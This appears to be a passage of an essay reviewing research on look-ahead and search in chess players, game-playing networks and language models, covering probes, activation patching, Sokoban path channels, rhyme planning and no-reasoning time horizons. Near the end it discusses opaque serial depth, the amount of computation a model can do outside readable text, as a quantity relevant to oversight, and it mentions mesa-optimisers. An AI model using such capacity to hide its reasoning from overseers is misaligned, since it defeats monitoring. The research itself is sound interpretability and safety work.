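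A high correlation shows that the same people do well at both speeds, but not how much weaker they play at the faster one. If blitz made every player exactly 300 points weaker, the correlation would be perfect, even if all the lost strength had come from search. Burns's argument also assumes that blitz leaves hardly any time to search, which *There Is Time for Calculation in Speed Chess* (2016) disputes. Other researchers have found that normal ratings predict results less well as time limits get shorter.

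### Counting grandmasters' blunders

Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst tried to measure the loss directly in 2003. They collected hundreds of games by the same 23 grandmasters, many of them from an annual tournament in Monaco. A chess program flagged a move as a blunder if it was at least one and a half pawns worse than the program's own choice.

| Type of game | Average time per move | Blunders per 1,000 moves |
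|---|---|---|
| Classical | About 3 minutes | 5.02 |
| Rapid | Less than 30 seconds | 6.85 |
| Rapid, without sight of the board | About the same | 7.63 |

Chabris and Hearst took the substantial increase in blunders from classical to rapid chess as evidence that search matters more than Chase and Simon had thought. Gobet thought the same figures supported the importance of pattern recognition. The grandmasters had less than a sixth of the usual time, yet they made only 36.5% more blunders, or fewer than two extra per thousand moves. He argued that if search were the key to their skill, their play should have worsened much more.

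However, even a player who relied entirely on search might play only slightly worse with much less time. Suppose a player considers four moves at every turn and looks six plies ahead, which makes 4⁶, or 4,096, lines of play. With a sixth of the time, the player can examine about 683 lines, enough to look four plies ahead (256 lines) and part of the way to five (1,024). Cutting the search by five-sixths therefore reduces its depth by less than two plies, and the player might still foresee most blunders.

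The two sides could interpret the same result in opposite ways because neither theory had predicted how many more blunders to expect. Gobet conceded that nobody could say whether the increase was large without such a prediction, or at least the blunder rates of weaker players for comparison. He also noted that accumulated small errors often decide top-level games, and a count of blunders misses these. Chabris and Hearst concluded, in the abstract reprinted in Chabris's *Selected Publications*, that pattern recognition and looking ahead both seem important and that the controversy is "perhaps fruitless".

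The blindfold games also bear on search, because a player who can't see the board has to remember the current position while imagining future ones. Chabris and Hearst found no reliable difference between blindfold and ordinary rapid games. In *Does Playing Blindfold Chess Reduce the Quality of Game*, Jeremic, Vukmirovic and Radojicic (2010) rechecked the Monaco games with a stronger program and added games from 2002 to 2007.

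| Monaco tournaments | Blunders per 1,000 moves, rapid | Blunders per 1,000 moves, blindfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1993–1998 | 7.21 | 9.02 |
| 2002–2007 | 5.84 | 8.42 |

In the later games, the players clearly blundered more when they couldn't see the board. The stronger program also found more blunders in the old games than Chabris and Hearst had, so the counts depend partly on the program. Jeremic and colleagues think rapid play improved mainly because most tournaments shortened their time limits starting in 2000, which forced players to get used to thinking faster. If they are right, practice had made up for some of the lost thinking time.

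### Measuring search directly

In *Adaptive expert decision making* (2004), Campitelli and Gobet suspected that earlier experiments had used positions that were too easy, so they gave players very complex ones. Stronger players searched faster, looked further ahead and examined more positions. Strong masters' figures were sometimes ten times higher than those in earlier studies. In memory tests and in choices limited to ten seconds, the same players behaved much as recognition theories predict. Campitelli and Gobet concluded that experts switch between recognition and extensive search depending on the task, and that psychologists had greatly underestimated how much experts can search.

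In 2011, researchers repeated de Groot's procedure with 22 players and found that grandmasters and international masters searched faster than weaker players. De Groot was still right, though, that masters are better at choosing what to examine.

In Moxley and colleagues' experiment, strong players usually abandoned their first idea in difficult positions. Chassy and colleagues report that, in the same experiment, the quality of the first move a player mentioned accounted for 7.8% of the variation in skill, and the quality of the final move for 15.2%. So the gap between stronger and weaker players became clearer after they had deliberated.

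The first move a player proposes may already depend partly on search. Chassy and colleagues point out that players usually spend some time familiarizing themselves with the position before they propose a move, an average of 3.1 minutes in de Groot's study. If they examine some lines during that time, comparing the first move proposed with the one finally chosen understates how much search contributes.

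### Planning depth in four-in-a-row

Chess is so complicated that researchers find it hard to estimate how far ahead a player looks without asking the player. Most planning tasks in psychology end after a few steps, so nobody can plan any deeper. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) used a game of intermediate difficulty. Two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. In an earlier version of the study, van Opheusden, Galbiati and colleagues (2021) explain that they wanted a game new to people, so that the players would have a lot to learn.

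They modelled each player with a form of *best-first search*, which always extends the line of play that looks best so far. Suppose a player rates three possible moves 6, 5 and 1. The search first examines the opponent's replies to the move rated 6. If one reply blocks the player's row and lowers that move's score to 2, the search turns to the move rated 5 and may never examine the move rated 1. The researchers adjusted the model to match each person's moves as closely as possible, then measured how deeply it searched.

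By this measure, people planned further ahead as they became more expert. The depth is inferred from their moves, so a player who had learned to recognise a winning pattern might look like one who had searched for it. But Oxford Talks' summary of the research, *Human planning in large state spaces*, says the model also predicts where people look, how they move the mouse and how long they take. An explanation based on recognition alone would have to account for those results as well.

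Better pattern recognition seems to partly explain the deeper planning. According to SciTechDaily, the researchers found that people planned better because they recognised patterns faster and more accurately. *Searching for answers* (Gobet and Waters, 2023) describes the study as a contribution to an important debate over whether expertise comes mostly from recognition or from search.

The players searched least deeply when they started, which was also when they knew least about the game. This result complicates the idea that search takes over when knowledge is lacking. Looking several moves ahead requires a player to see quickly which moves are worth following, keep the imagined board in mind and judge the final position, and all of these get easier with practice.

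### How stored patterns help a player search

Gobet built these effects into SEARCH, a computer model of chess thinking. *A pattern-recognition theory of search in expert problem solving* describes the model's *templates*, which are chunks that have grown into larger structures with slots for details that vary. A template helps a player store new information quickly and makes up for a fading mental picture of the board. It lets a player search among general types of position as well as individual moves.

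With 150,000 stored chunks, roughly a grandmaster's knowledge, the model took 62% of the moves it considered from templates, 23% from ordinary chunks and 15% from rules of thumb. These figures describe the program and not real grandmasters, but they show how a search can get most of its candidate moves from recognition. AlphaZero's network similarly guides which moves its tree search examines.

Stored patterns can make a search longer or shorter. They help a player find plausible moves quickly and so follow a line further, but they also let the player judge a position without following it to the end. This may be why stronger players searched more in some experiments, while grandmasters searched less than masters in others.

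Thinking time is hard to interpret. Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners (2022) say it is unresolved whether fast or slow decisions are better. In professional chess, faster moves tend to go with better results, but this doesn't mean that thinking makes moves worse. Players probably move quickly when the right move is obvious and think longer when they are in trouble.

A better comparison accounts for how much further calculation would improve the choice of move in each position. Recent research on a large collection of online games estimated this *value of computation*, using the chess program Stockfish to assess the moves. Time pressure affected both how long people thought and how well they played, and these effects varied with the value of computation.

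The kind of position also matters. *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition* (Medvegy et al., 2022) compared strategic positions, which require long-term plans, with tactical ones, which depend on short sequences of moves. Less skilled players did worse in the tactical positions, especially under time pressure. A tactical sequence can fail because one piece is on a different square, so a move that usually works in similar positions may be a mistake.

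The variant Chess960 would allow a cleaner test of what players do when their stored knowledge doesn't fit the position. The pieces on the back row start in one of 960 arrangements, so memorised openings are mostly useless, but the rules hardly change. If extra thinking time makes up for missing patterns, it should improve the first ten moves more in Chess960 than in ordinary chess. If search depends on familiar patterns, extra time should help less than the difficulty of the positions would suggest, at least until more familiar arrangements appear.

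## Look-ahead inside game-playing neural networks

Researchers can run a chess-playing network without a search program, whereas they cannot stop a grandmaster from looking ahead. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took 10 million games from Lichess and used the chess engine Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. Stockfish searched for 0.05 seconds per move and produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would take one machine about 24 years. They then trained transformers to predict these estimates. The largest had 16 layers and 270 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

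To choose a move, the program runs the network once for each legal move, about 30 times in a typical position, and plays the move with the highest predicted chance of winning. It never works through the opponent's replies. It still reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess, which Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level. Against other programs its rating was only 2299, perhaps because programs punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely and don't resign when they are losing.

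The table compares the network with other players in the researchers' own tournament. Leela Chess Zero, usually called Leela, is a free program that learns much as AlphaZero does. A puzzle counts as solved only if the player finds every move of the solution.

| Player | Search during play | Puzzles solved | Tournament rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest network of Ruoss and colleagues | None | 95.4% | 2299 |
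| Leela's move probabilities alone | None | 88.6% | 2292 |
| Leela's position values alone | Tries each legal move and scores the result | 95.9% | 2418 |
| Leela with tree search | 400 visits | 99.6% | 2858 |
| Stockfish, as used for the training data | 0.05 seconds per legal move | 99.8% | 2711 |

Ruoss and colleagues call the third player searchless, but it tries each move and scores the resulting position, which is a search one move deep. Search also looks less useful judged by the puzzle scores than by the ratings. The network is rated 412 points below Stockfish, the engine it learned from, so its expected score against Stockfish is only about 9%.

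The network also can't detect when a position is about to occur for the third time, which makes the game a draw, because its input is only the current position. It can also fail to finish a won game. When several moves all look almost certain to win, it may switch from one winning plan to another at each turn. Ruoss and colleagues dealt with this by using Stockfish to choose the move whenever the top five moves all scored above 99%, so the program had some help from search in games it was already winning.

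The paper's original title was *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*. The later title is more accurate because Stockfish had searched every position in the training data, so the network's skill is amortised search. The network did not simply memorise Stockfish's answers, since only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in its training data. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), a paper on Leela's newer networks, also describes the work as distilling a search-based algorithm into a transformer.

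### Unfamiliar boards

New positions from ordinary games are only slightly novel, so Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) tested stranger ones in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*. They trained a network of the same size to copy Stockfish's chosen move, leaving out of the training data every position that only pawn promotion could produce, such as one with three white queens. They then tested it on the kinds of position they had left out, on the shuffled starting positions of Chess960, and on invented boards with up to 15 white knights.

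| Test positions | Legal moves | Stockfish's first choice | One of Stockfish's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary games | 100% | 56% | 94% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96% | 23% | 89% |
| Two bishops on squares of the same colour | 98% | 31% | 50% |
| Extra pieces, such as a third queen | 97% | 30% | 43% |
| Invented boards with many knights | 90% | 2% | 14% |

The network nearly always made legal moves, but the moves it chose were much worse. Part of the drop comes from positions with many good moves, where failing to match Stockfish's first choice matters little. But the network was also weaker than engines that search in full games of Chess960, though the gap was smaller when it played Lichess users. This supports a moderate form of premise 3, in which learned responses carry over to unfamiliar situations but get worse as the situations become less familiar.

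A network without a search program might still look ahead inside a single forward pass. Ruoss and colleagues varied the number of layers in smaller networks while holding the number of parameters constant. Puzzle accuracy rose from 41% with four layers to 80% with eight, and levelled off at around sixteen layers. They suggest that deeper networks may perform more steps of a search-like computation. But extra layers help with many kinds of computation, so the only way to tell whether a network is looking ahead is to examine its internal activity.

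### Probes and interventions

A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to read a particular fact from a network's internal activity, such as where a rook will go two turns from now. The probe might be computing the answer itself, so researchers train a second probe on an untrained network, or on the board alone, and compare the two. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it.

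In a *causal intervention*, researchers change a network's internal activity and check whether its output changes. In one version, *activation patching*, they run the network on two nearly identical positions and copy a small part of the activity from one run into the other. If the network then becomes less likely to choose its original move, the activity that was replaced held information the choice depended on.

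### Future moves in Leela

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) used both methods on a 15-layer Leela network that produces probabilities for all legal moves in one pass. The network keeps a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine what it stores for each one. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White moves a rook to h4, giving checkmate. If Leela looks ahead, the numbers for h4 should affect its choice of the knight move.

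Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept about 22,500. In each of these, Leela gave every one of the player's moves a probability of at least 50%, a much smaller network gave each of them no more than 10%, and the opponent's reply was fairly obvious. This selected puzzles that Leela could solve but simple heuristics probably could not.

For each puzzle, the researchers found a small change to the board, such as an extra pawn, that spoiled the winning move according to Leela but hardly affected the smaller network's output. They then patched one square in one layer at a time. The changed square mattered most in early layers, the destination of the follow-up move (h4 in the example) in middle layers, and the destination of the first move (g6) in late layers.

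The average effect of patching the follow-up square in layer 10 would cut the probability of the correct move from 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential of the other squares would, on average, cut it only to 37%.

The researchers also traced how this information travels. Leela passes information between squares through 360 *attention heads*, one of which often linked the follow-up square to the first move's square. Removing this link would have cut a 50% probability to 18% or less in more than a tenth of the puzzles. Removing it had a much larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 links together.

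Other heads follow the moves of a particular piece, such as a rook. When Jenner and colleagues blocked these heads from carrying information away from the follow-up square, the effect was at least as large in 60% of the puzzles they tested. Leela apparently uses these heads to compute what a piece could do from its future square. A probe identified the follow-up move in 92% of puzzles, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network.

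This is strong evidence that Leela looks ahead in these puzzles, but it doesn't show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary games, because the researchers chose positions likely to require it. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent captured the piece that had just moved, compared with 47% of the original set, and the effects were weaker in puzzles without such a capture. The square of the opponent's reply had little effect when it differed from the other two squares, possibly because the replies were so obvious.

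### Longer lines and alternative moves

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs that the same network looks up to seven moves ahead, counting both sides' moves. The seventh move is therefore the player's fourth, and probes identified its destination square only slightly better than probes on an untrained network. The player's third move had a clearer effect on the network's choice, though it barely mattered in some kinds of puzzle.

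The attention head that Jenner and colleagues had found mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and the player then moved to a different square, especially if checkmate followed. Another head mattered more in lines without checkmate. Leela therefore seems to use several specialised mechanisms instead of one general method of looking ahead. But the first head responded to the same pattern of squares whether it occurred early or late in a line.

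Jenner and colleagues had followed only one line of play in each puzzle. To study alternatives, Cruz used 609 puzzles in which Leela gave two different first moves roughly equal probability. Patching the follow-up square in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the other line. This suggests that what happens later in each line affects the score of its first move. It doesn't show that Leela compares the lines in a separate step, because the probabilities must add up to 100%, so lowering one move's probability raises the others.

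In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke down the activity of a newer Leela network into simpler features and traced which features influenced each candidate move. Different candidates depended on largely separate chains of features, as they would if the network assessed several moves in parallel. Leela's design encourages this separation because the network calculates each move's final score from the activity on that move's starting and destination squares.

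These results come close to showing that Leela scores alternatives by their consequences, but none shows it rejecting a promising line after finding a flaw in it. Cruz also concedes that the experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. A network trained on many similar sacrifices might recognise the knight move and the rook move as two parts of one familiar pattern, as a human master might.

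### When caution overrides look-ahead

Leela can also look ahead correctly and still choose the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied the network's final move-choosing step to each earlier layer's activity to see which move Leela would pick if it stopped there. In many puzzles, an intermediate layer favoured the winning move, but the final output did not. Using selection rules like those of Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", compared with 23,601 that Leela solved.

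The look-ahead mechanism still worked in the forgotten puzzles. The follow-up square again had an unusually large effect, and a probe identified the follow-up move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. But 87% of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and Leela usually chose a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues found that Leela's late layers give increasing weight to safety.

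To test whether this caution caused the forgetting, the researchers changed the activity near the end of the network so that it put less weight on the opponent's threats. Leela then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led Leela to solve 519 that it had previously failed and fail 129 that it had previously solved.

Leela also estimates the value of each position. In 97% of forgotten puzzles, its estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move it chose, so a program that tried both moves and compared the values would almost always have chosen correctly. Leela's full engine did find the solutions when it had enough time to search. The network's single pass therefore looked ahead in these puzzles but, unlike a search, didn't reliably use the result to choose its move.

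The training method doesn't seem to have required this caution. Sandmann and colleagues ran the kind of search that produces Leela's training targets, and on average it put 93% of its visits on the correct move. More likely, safe moves are usually best in the games Leela trained on, and the preference for them carries over to rare positions where they are not. Lin and colleagues found a similar case in the newer network, which gave a checkmate in one move a probability of 29% and another move 36%. They traced this to excessive weight on defence.

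### A Sokoban network with no planner

Leela learned from the results of tree searches, so its look-ahead may have developed as a way of imitating them. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network to play Sokoban from reward alone, with no search results to imitate. The levels were rooms of 10 × 10 squares with four boxes and four targets. The player can push boxes but not pull them, so a single wrong push can make a level unsolvable. These small levels are far from the worst cases that make Sokoban hard in theory.

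The network stores numbers for each square of the board and updates them using the numbers for neighbouring squares. It has three layers, runs through them three times before each move, and carries its internal state over to the next move. It has no built-in planner or model of how boxes move. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99% of new levels from the easiest set. It also handled seven boxes instead of four with only a small loss of performance.

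Guez and colleagues made trained networks stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The networks solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels with this extra computing time. The researchers treated such gains, along with the ability to handle new layouts and to learn from relatively few levels, as signs of planning. But extra steps can help without search, as they do in repeated squaring.

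An explicit search still solved more of the hardest levels. A larger version of the network solved 80% of them in under 48 minutes, while a tree search guided by a small network solved 94% in 10 hours.

### Reading and editing the network's plans

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked inside a network of the same design. Before calling it a planner, they required evidence that it forms plans, that it evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and that the plans influence its actions.

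The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which a box would next leave it. These probes did far better than probes given only the board. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

Bush and colleagues could then track how plans developed. The network extended several routes at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. In some levels it started with an obvious route that turned out to be blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. In others it changed which box would go to which target. When the researchers made the network wait five steps, the plans they read from it became steadily more accurate.

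To test whether the plans mattered, they built levels with a short route and a long one. They added activity meaning "never" to squares on the short route, and activity pointing towards the start of the long route. The table shows how often the network solved the level by the long route after these edits and after random edits of similar size.

| Layer edited | Player takes long route | After random edit | Box takes long route | After random edit |
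|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

In examples the researchers examined, the edits changed the rest of the plan as well as the next move. Bush and colleagues also give examples in which the network still forms plans when walls appear or disappear during a level. This is similar to walling off a box in the rat's maze, although a few examples are weaker evidence than a systematic test.

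In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that a network's internal plan predicted its actions about 50 steps in advance. Training had also encouraged the network to sometimes pace in circles at the start of a level, which gave it more time to compute before pushing a box.

### How a plan grows and shrinks

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of how the network builds a plan. The researchers found that the network stores its plan in *path channels*. Each channel stands for one direction and holds one number for every square. A high number in a "right" channel for boxes means a box on that square will go right.

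The network first raises the activations near boxes and targets. Its connections then spread this activation forwards from a box to the square a push would move it to, or backwards from a target to the square the box would come from. The connections that continue in a straight line are stronger than those that turn, so a route usually turns only when it can't go straight. Walls and other obstacles add negative activation, which spreads back along a route and erases it. When two directions compete on the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains.

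Suppose a target is three squares to the right of a box, with a wall directly in front of the target. The box could go around the wall along the row below. Here is a simplified version of how the plan might develop.

| Round | Straight route | Route round the wall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A "right" signal appears on the box's square | A "down" signal appears on the box's square, and an "up" signal below the target |
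| 2 | The "right" signal spreads to the next square, which faces the wall | "Right" signals appear in the lower row, next to each end of the route |
| 3 | The wall's negative number cancels the signal beside it | The two ends meet |
| 4 | The negative number spreads back to the box's square | The completed route strengthens "down" on the box's square |
| 5 | "Down" suppresses what remains of "right" | The plan is to push the box down |

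Taufeeque and colleagues tested parts of this account by altering the network. When they cut the connections through which "down" and "right" suppress each other, two equally good routes both stayed active. When they made the spreading connections 1.4 times as strong, the network solved a level of 40 × 40 squares, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 levels. They also tried to change the player's next move by editing the path channels for players and boxes, and succeeded 88% of the time.

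These edits show why a probe can be an imperfect guide to what a network uses. For the player's own movements, edits based on path channels worked 53% of the time, compared with only 21% for edits based on earlier probes. The probes had also picked up activity that merely accompanied the plan.

This mechanism is closer to search over consequences than anything researchers have found in Leela. The network develops several routes, represents where each push would take a box, weakens routes that run into obstacles and acts on the strongest signal. But it doesn't keep these steps separate or compare complete plans. It usually takes shorter routes because their two ends meet sooner, and the researchers could use this to make it choose the longer of two routes.

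Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a *mesa-optimiser*, Hubinger and colleagues' term for a learned system that is itself an optimiser. The network fits that definition reasonably well if the signals in its path channels count as an explicit objective. Those signals reflect which routes reach a target and which fail, but the network has no separate part that represents a goal and scores plans against it.

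### What training and design contributed

The Sokoban results support one part of the safety argument, that a system can become a planner even if its builders reward only success and never give it a planning algorithm. But the builders chose a design that suits Sokoban. The network has units for each square, connections between neighbouring squares and time to repeat its calculations, all of which help when a plan is a route across a map. When Guez and colleagues tried a recurrent network without this map-like layout, it solved only 74% of the easiest levels, and a network of that general type gained nothing from extra time.

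Planning may not depend on all of these features. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a Sokoban network without loops and in a simplified Pac-Man network with loops. They say it remains unknown whether a generic network can learn to plan in a generic environment. New Sokoban levels are also only moderately novel, because the network had already learned how pushes work and only needed to apply that knowledge to a different layout.

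Finding a plan inside a successful network doesn't show that the network needed one to succeed. Taufeeque and colleagues came closest to testing this when they repeatedly erased the memory stored in the path channels, which reduced the share of levels solved by 58%, compared with 11% for the other channels. The network clearly relied on its stored plans, but it wasn't retrained after losing them. A network trained without such a memory might have learned another way to solve the same levels.

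## Language models: single passes and written reasoning

Unlike a Sokoban network, which works on a map of its board, a language model works on text. In each forward pass it produces one *token*, a word or piece of a word, and most of its training rewards it only for predicting the next token correctly. It might write good sentences without preparing for later words. If it searches, it could do so inside a forward pass or in the text it writes before answering.

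### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic looked for planning inside Claude 3.5 Haiku by having it complete rhyming couplets. Haiku could have planned its rhymes in advance or chosen each one only when it reached the end of the line. Given a first line ending in "grab it", it wrote, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers broke its internal activity down into *features*, patterns that each stand for a recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line.

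When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, Haiku wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. In a poem whose first line was about moonlight, inserting a feature for "green" changed the next line from "Illuminating the peaceful night" to "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In a sample of 25 poems, lines ended with the inserted word 70% of the time. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because Haiku doesn't always plan or because their method misses some features.

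This is clear evidence of look-ahead, since a representation of a future word shapes the words before it, but weaker evidence of search. Haiku had at least two candidate words active at once, but the experiment doesn't show that it predicted how each line would turn out and compared the results. It may have produced "rabbit" only because the word rhymes and is associated with carrots.

### How planning grows with scale

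Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for planning within a model's internal activity. A representation of a later word must cause the model to produce that word (forward planning) and to choose earlier words that suit it (backward planning).

Researchers tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an" because the word after it is "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a", and only the largest reliably chose "an" when it was right. Features for the coming noun were active before the article, and removing them made correct uses of "an" less likely. Making these features five times as strong greatly improved the results of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models on sentences they had got wrong. Some smaller models could work out the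 coming word but failed to choose earlier words that fit it, and produced phrases like "there are 1 dog".

The couplets showed much less planning. The largest Qwen model rhymed about 60% of the time, but it usually began the second line without planning a particular ending. Near the end of that line, it retrieved the sound it had to match from the first line. Hanna and Ameisen could change the rhyme by altering features at the end of the first line, but the words leading up to the new rhyme suited it no better than the original words did. They found backward planning only over short phrases such as "in the night".

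Hanna and Ameisen suspect that planning uses a lot of a network's capacity, so training develops it only after easier improvements run out. Ordinary training also supplies the correct earlier words every time, so a model never has to continue from an "a" that it chose badly. Reinforcement learning makes a model continue from its own words, and might therefore encourage planning more.

Whether a model plans a rhyme at the line break depends on more than its size. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested more than ten models from three families. In each family, probes at the line break predicted the coming rhyme better in larger models. But when Ma and Rui replaced the activity there with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B switched rhymes, up to 63% of the time. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B did not switch, and their rhymes still depended on the first line's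 rhyming word. *What's the plan?* (2026) found a similar difference between smaller models. Steering the rhyme at the line break worked in Gemma 2 9B but not in Llama 3.1 8B. Probes alone would have suggested that many more of these models plan at the line break.

### Sums from partial rules

Arithmetic is a good place to test the rival explanation, that a model combines many learned responses. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin and colleagues (2024) traced how language models do simple sums and found that individual neurons carried partial rules, with no general procedure like the one taught in schools. One neuron, for example, favours answers between 4 and 6. Each rule is too crude to give the answer alone, but together they usually favour the right one.

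Anthropic's researchers later found a related method in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model does two calculations at the same time. One estimates that the sum is near 92, and the other uses the stored fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. Like Levesque's pamphlet of single-digit sums, this method covers many problems with a few stored facts and no search.

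The stored facts also apply in very different contexts. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was active when Haiku predicted times in an astronomical table and when it worked out a journal's publication year from its volume number. A collection of partial rules can therefore be more flexible than the word "heuristic" suggests, at least when an unfamiliar problem contains a familiar step.

### Learning to search a graph

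Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, tested whether a transformer can learn to search. They trained small transformers to work out which points are connected, given a list of points and the links between them. With the right mix of examples, the transformers learned a real search procedure. The network keeps a set of reachable points for every point in parallel, and each layer enlarges these sets by combining them. The number of points the network can cover grows exponentially with the number of layers, as theory allows.

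But the transformers had more trouble learning the task as the graphs grew. Adding parameters didn't solve the problem, and neither did letting the network write out its search step by step. This last result is surprising because written steps remove the limit that a fixed number of layers imposes. It suggests that the transformers struggled to learn the search procedure, rather than lacking enough steps to carry it out.

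Size matters less when the graph has a regular layout. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) found that transformers approached 100% accuracy on grids as the grids grew, but failed to learn connectivity in graphs made of separate chains. A larger grid provides more training examples, and the network can learn a shortcut, as with Nim, by comparing the positions of two points. If every street in a town runs one way, either north or east, a driver can tell without searching that any corner neither south nor west of the start is reachable.

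### How much a model can solve without writing

The networks in these experiments were small. To measure what leading models can do without written reasoning, researchers ask for an immediate answer and calculate a *time horizon*, which is how long humans need for tasks that the model gets right half the time. *Measuring no CoT math time horizon* (Ryan Greenblatt, 2025) did this with fairly easy competition problems. ("CoT" means chain of thought, or written reasoning.) Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes, and the horizon of leading models had been doubling about every nine months. Greenblatt had no recorded human times, so he asked Opus 4.5 to estimate how long a typical contestant would need.

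OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra broke this trend in September 2026. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) puts its horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes, on a set of 37 kinds of task. GPT-5.5 had scored 3 minutes on the same kinds of task. The UK AI Security Institute estimated GPT-6 Astra's horizon at 30 minutes, using mathematics alone. Earlier in 2026, the researchers who built the set of 37 had predicted that horizons would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

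The estimate for Astra is rough because Astra answered at least 98% of questions correctly on ten kinds of task, leaving too few hard ones. A curve fitted to the short-answer results gives 2.5 hours. To get a more plausible figure, the researchers added ten imaginary kinds of task that would take people between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail them all. This reduced the estimate to 19 minutes. A commenter objected that Astra might well succeed on some of these tasks, and that its results don't fit a single horizon.

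The scores on individual tasks support the commenter's last point. Here is the share of questions each model answered correctly without written reasoning.

| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Following a chain of up to ten look-ups | 63% | 100% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Tower of London, a puzzle about rearranging balls on pegs | 37% | 70% |
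| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
| KenKen, a number puzzle like sudoku with sums | 3% | 15% |

Psychologists use the Tower of London to test planning, so Astra may be looking ahead within a single pass. It may instead have learned shortcuts, and we can't tell which from the scores. Astra remains weak at sudoku, crosswords and KenKen, where people often make a tentative entry, find a conflict and erase it. We would expect this if a single pass were poor at trying options and undoing them, but the puzzles differ from the other tasks in many other ways.

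Rohan Subramani examined the limits more closely with questions he wrote himself, so that no model could have memorised the answers. One series asked for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. Belgrade's airport is named after the inventor. The easiest version named Belgrade, and each harder version replaced a name with a description the model had to work out.

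| Starting point of the question | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Subramani concludes that Astra can chain four or five steps when some of the facts are fairly rare, while Sol can chain two or three. He thinks people who knew the facts could answer the hardest questions in under two minutes. Astra often gets those questions wrong, even though it can solve mathematics problems that take people much longer. The time people need is therefore a poor guide to how many steps a model takes in sequence. None of these questions requires comparing options, so they measure sequential recall rather than search.

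Astra's improvement doesn't seem to come from a much deeper network. Sebastian Raschka discusses reports that Astra is a *looped transformer*, which sends its activity through the same layers more than once. OpenAI has not confirmed this, and its chief scientist says only that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* tries to measure the quantity relevant to oversight, which is the longest chain of computation a model can complete without passing through readable text. A model that makes better use of the same depth can do more unseen work without changing this measure.

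### Where backtracking comes from

When models write out their reasoning, they do try things and take them back. Raschka gives the example of a model looking for two numbers whose sum is 10 and whose product is 21. It tries 5 and 5, finds that the product is 25, and then tries 3 and 7.

Developers strengthen this behaviour with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several attempts at each problem, and the program marks only the final answers. Training then makes the text of successful attempts more likely and that of failed attempts less likely. If attempts in which the model checks its work succeed more often, training will make such checking more common, even if nobody tells the model to do it.

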